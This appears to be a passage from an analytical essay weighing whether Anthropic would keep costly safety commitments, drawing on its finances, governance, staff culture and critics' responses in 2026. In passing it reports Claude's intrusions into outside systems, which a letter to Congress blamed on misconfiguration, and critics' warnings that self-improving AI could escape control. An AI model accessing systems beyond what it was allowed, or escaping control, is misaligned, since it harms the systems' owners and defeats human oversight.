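CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, gives a reason to doubt this. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on alignment research, and then finish the race. If so, pausing near the end would help Anthropic win, because a system it couldn't control would be of little use to it. A self-interested developer would pause there too. CA23 also expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then, which would limit how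 long it could pause.

The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on what a few executives expect and how far ahead they plan. For a developer that has kept its commitments when about $1 billion was at stake, an estimate near the one in the table's third row seems more defensible than 72%. Someone who thinks these executives mainly want to be first, and can show that they gave up some of their lead to keep a commitment, has grounds for a higher estimate.

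### Rich companies, new owners and worried staff

A rich company can afford sacrifices that would ruin a poor one. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that a private placement alongside the share sale raised another $26 billion. Losing $1 billion is minor for a company with that much money.

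Still, a company that cares only about money will refuse to lose a billion dollars unless it gets something back, however rich it is. Wealth matters for two other reasons. A slightly better reputation is worth more to a trillion-dollar company than to a small one, so R grows with size. And executives who aren't short of money can act on a weak concern for safety that they would drop under pressure. It therefore helps to restate the prices in the threshold model as shares of a company's value. When Anthropic went public, $1 billion was 0.07% of its value and $100 billion was nearly 7%. By this measure, a start-up worth $10 billion that gave up $100 million, or 1% of its value, would have shown more than Anthropic did.

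Leaders and owners also change, so a developer's past record may not describe the people now in charge. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it, NPR reports. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the founders and the trust hold the power, so "you either trust" them to balance society's interests "or you don't" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

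The founders who refused the Pentagon are still in charge, which is a reason to rely on the record for now. An outsider can adjust the forecast for possible turnover. If there is a 10% chance each year that control passes to people whom the record doesn't describe, and those people have only the starting 20% chance of keeping a commitment with $100 billion at stake, a forecast of 72% today becomes 58% for a decision three years away.

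The same people can also face new incentives. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and the company's 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. A decision that cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion would cost each founder over $1 billion and the employees perhaps $14 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to the Center for AI Safety, so most of their loss would fall on the causes they support. Most employees have made no such public pledge.

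Staff pressure can force a sacrifice that management did not want. Possible examples include Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and OpenAI's pause in August. To an outsider who cares only about conduct, the reason for the sacrifice is unimportant only as long as the researchers keep the same views and the same power, because a company that can't ignore its researchers will behave as if it were committed.

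Both may be changing at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has grown from a small group of safety-minded researchers to more than 5,000 people, and that former employees said it had at times struggled to keep its original culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz says much of Anthropic doesn't share the safety culture he finds among its technical staff, and he thinks OpenAI's problems run deeper. In one week, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. People who leave can warn the public but can no longer obstruct a launch from inside.

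### When the prize is dominance in advanced AI

A more radical objection is that the reward for being trusted, R, could be too large for any signal to work. Keeping a promise separates the two types only if it costs more than R. If being trusted brings a company closer to dominating the most powerful technology ever built, R might be $1 trillion. No developer could pay that much and survive, so opportunists would copy every sacrifice a committed developer could afford.

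R is smaller than the prize, though, because it is only the part that depends on being trusted. If dominance is worth $10 trillion and a reputation for safety raises a company's chance of achieving it by one percentage point, R is $100 billion. That is far more than any developer has given up by withholding a model, but it is a conceivable sum.

Anthropic's recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, may come close to being costly enough to separate trustworthy developers from opportunists. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the offer price. But an opportunist that valued trust at $100 billion would have made the same gift, particularly with a share sale weeks away. The gift also left Anthropic's models, computers and lead unchanged, so it hardly tests whether the company would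 stop.

Giving up part of a lead avoids the problem of scale. Suppose a delay lowers the developer's chance of winning by two percentage points, and the trust it earns raises that chance by one. An opportunist loses by delaying whether the prize is $10 billion or $10 trillion, because the expected loss and the expected gain both grow in proportion to the prize. Enormous rewards therefore weaken a fixed monetary sacrifice as evidence much more than they weaken a sacrifice of position. However, a sacrifice of position is harder to measure than money spent, because outsiders can only guess at a developer's chances of winning.

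Outsiders can also stop relying on the signal. The Business Times reports that Amodei wants the government to have the power to temporarily halt models too powerful to contain easily. If Congress granted that power, a forecast for the $100 billion case would depend mainly on the officials who held it.

### How observers read Anthropic's record in late 2026

By November 2026, people who knew Anthropic's record well had drawn opposite conclusions from it. Amodei defends the company with what he calls the race to the top. He argues that a company at the frontier shows careful practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to copy them. He accepts that a leading company also speeds up the field, but concludes that the track record "validates the overall strategy". At the Nasdaq opening he promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary"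 to be confident the systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

In October Amodei had argued the point with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin gave nine reasons for doubt, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Four concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of the company's AI development tasks. The others include the dropped commitment to pause, a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and a letter to Congress, later partly withdrawn, that blamed misconfiguration for Claude's intrusions into outside systems. Amodei called the four items about speed ordinary business and defended the framework changes as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic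 could have handled the letter, the bill and a remark about safety better.

Amodei answered with a list of nine costly decisions, including the hold on Mythos, and said they far outweighed Calvin's. Both lists need grouping before anyone weighs them. Calvin's four items about speed follow from a single decision to stay at the frontier. Amodei's support for export controls and the ban on Chinese-controlled customers both hinder Chinese rivals, while strict biology filters and the hold on Mythos both reduce the risk that Anthropic is sued over a criminal's misuse. His support for California's law, his policy essay and the company's long safety reports all help Anthropic influence regulation. The Pentagon refusal and the stock contribution each stand alone, so his nine decisions amount to about five pieces of evidence.

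The four items about speed have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a developer that sincerely believes it can improve the industry only from the front will buy as many chips as one that wants the money. Racing is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's type, but it still matters to the forecast. Even a committed developer has a reason to keep going when halting would cost $100 billion, if it believes that falling behind makes the world less safe.

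The Center for AI Safety organised the harshest public verdict, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before the listing. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape control. It says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories at launch, and the number later passed 1,000.

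The signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute. Its index had graded Anthropic highest of nine developers, but that grade was only a C+, so their signing doesn't contradict it. The list also includes people who want AI to advance faster, such as Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, so its length isn't evidence that the signatories share one argument. The statement includes no estimate of what Anthropic has sacrificed, and most professors gave up nothing by signing.

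Safety researchers may have had reason not to criticise Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the field's organisations and are roughly their only funders, and that this discourages criticism. The Center is an interested party and its claim is sweeping, but if it is even half right, outsiders should give little weight to the years in which safety groups said little against Anthropic, because one source of money could explain much of the silence. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, raises a similar suspicion from the political right. It points out that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

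Departing researchers have made financial sacrifices for their opinions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what would come next, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coxon thus accepted much of Anthropic's safety record but rejected the forecast that it would continue, as would an outsider who believed that any company will abandon its commitments if keeping them costs enough.

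*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An opportunistic developer would rather its senior staff didn't say such things, so the reply is mild evidence of candour, though it is also bad news about the danger.

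Other critics judge Anthropic by a different standard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A sincere company could still deserve that description if it is the fastest. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res (2026), argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that test, a list of sacrifices is irrelevant unless it includes a serious attempt to end the race. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

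The observers also disagree about how much restraint is needed. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he rejects an outright pause. If Lifland is right, the forecast's price of $100 billion is far too low, since a leading company would have to forgo new models for years. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to recognize this and then act on it.
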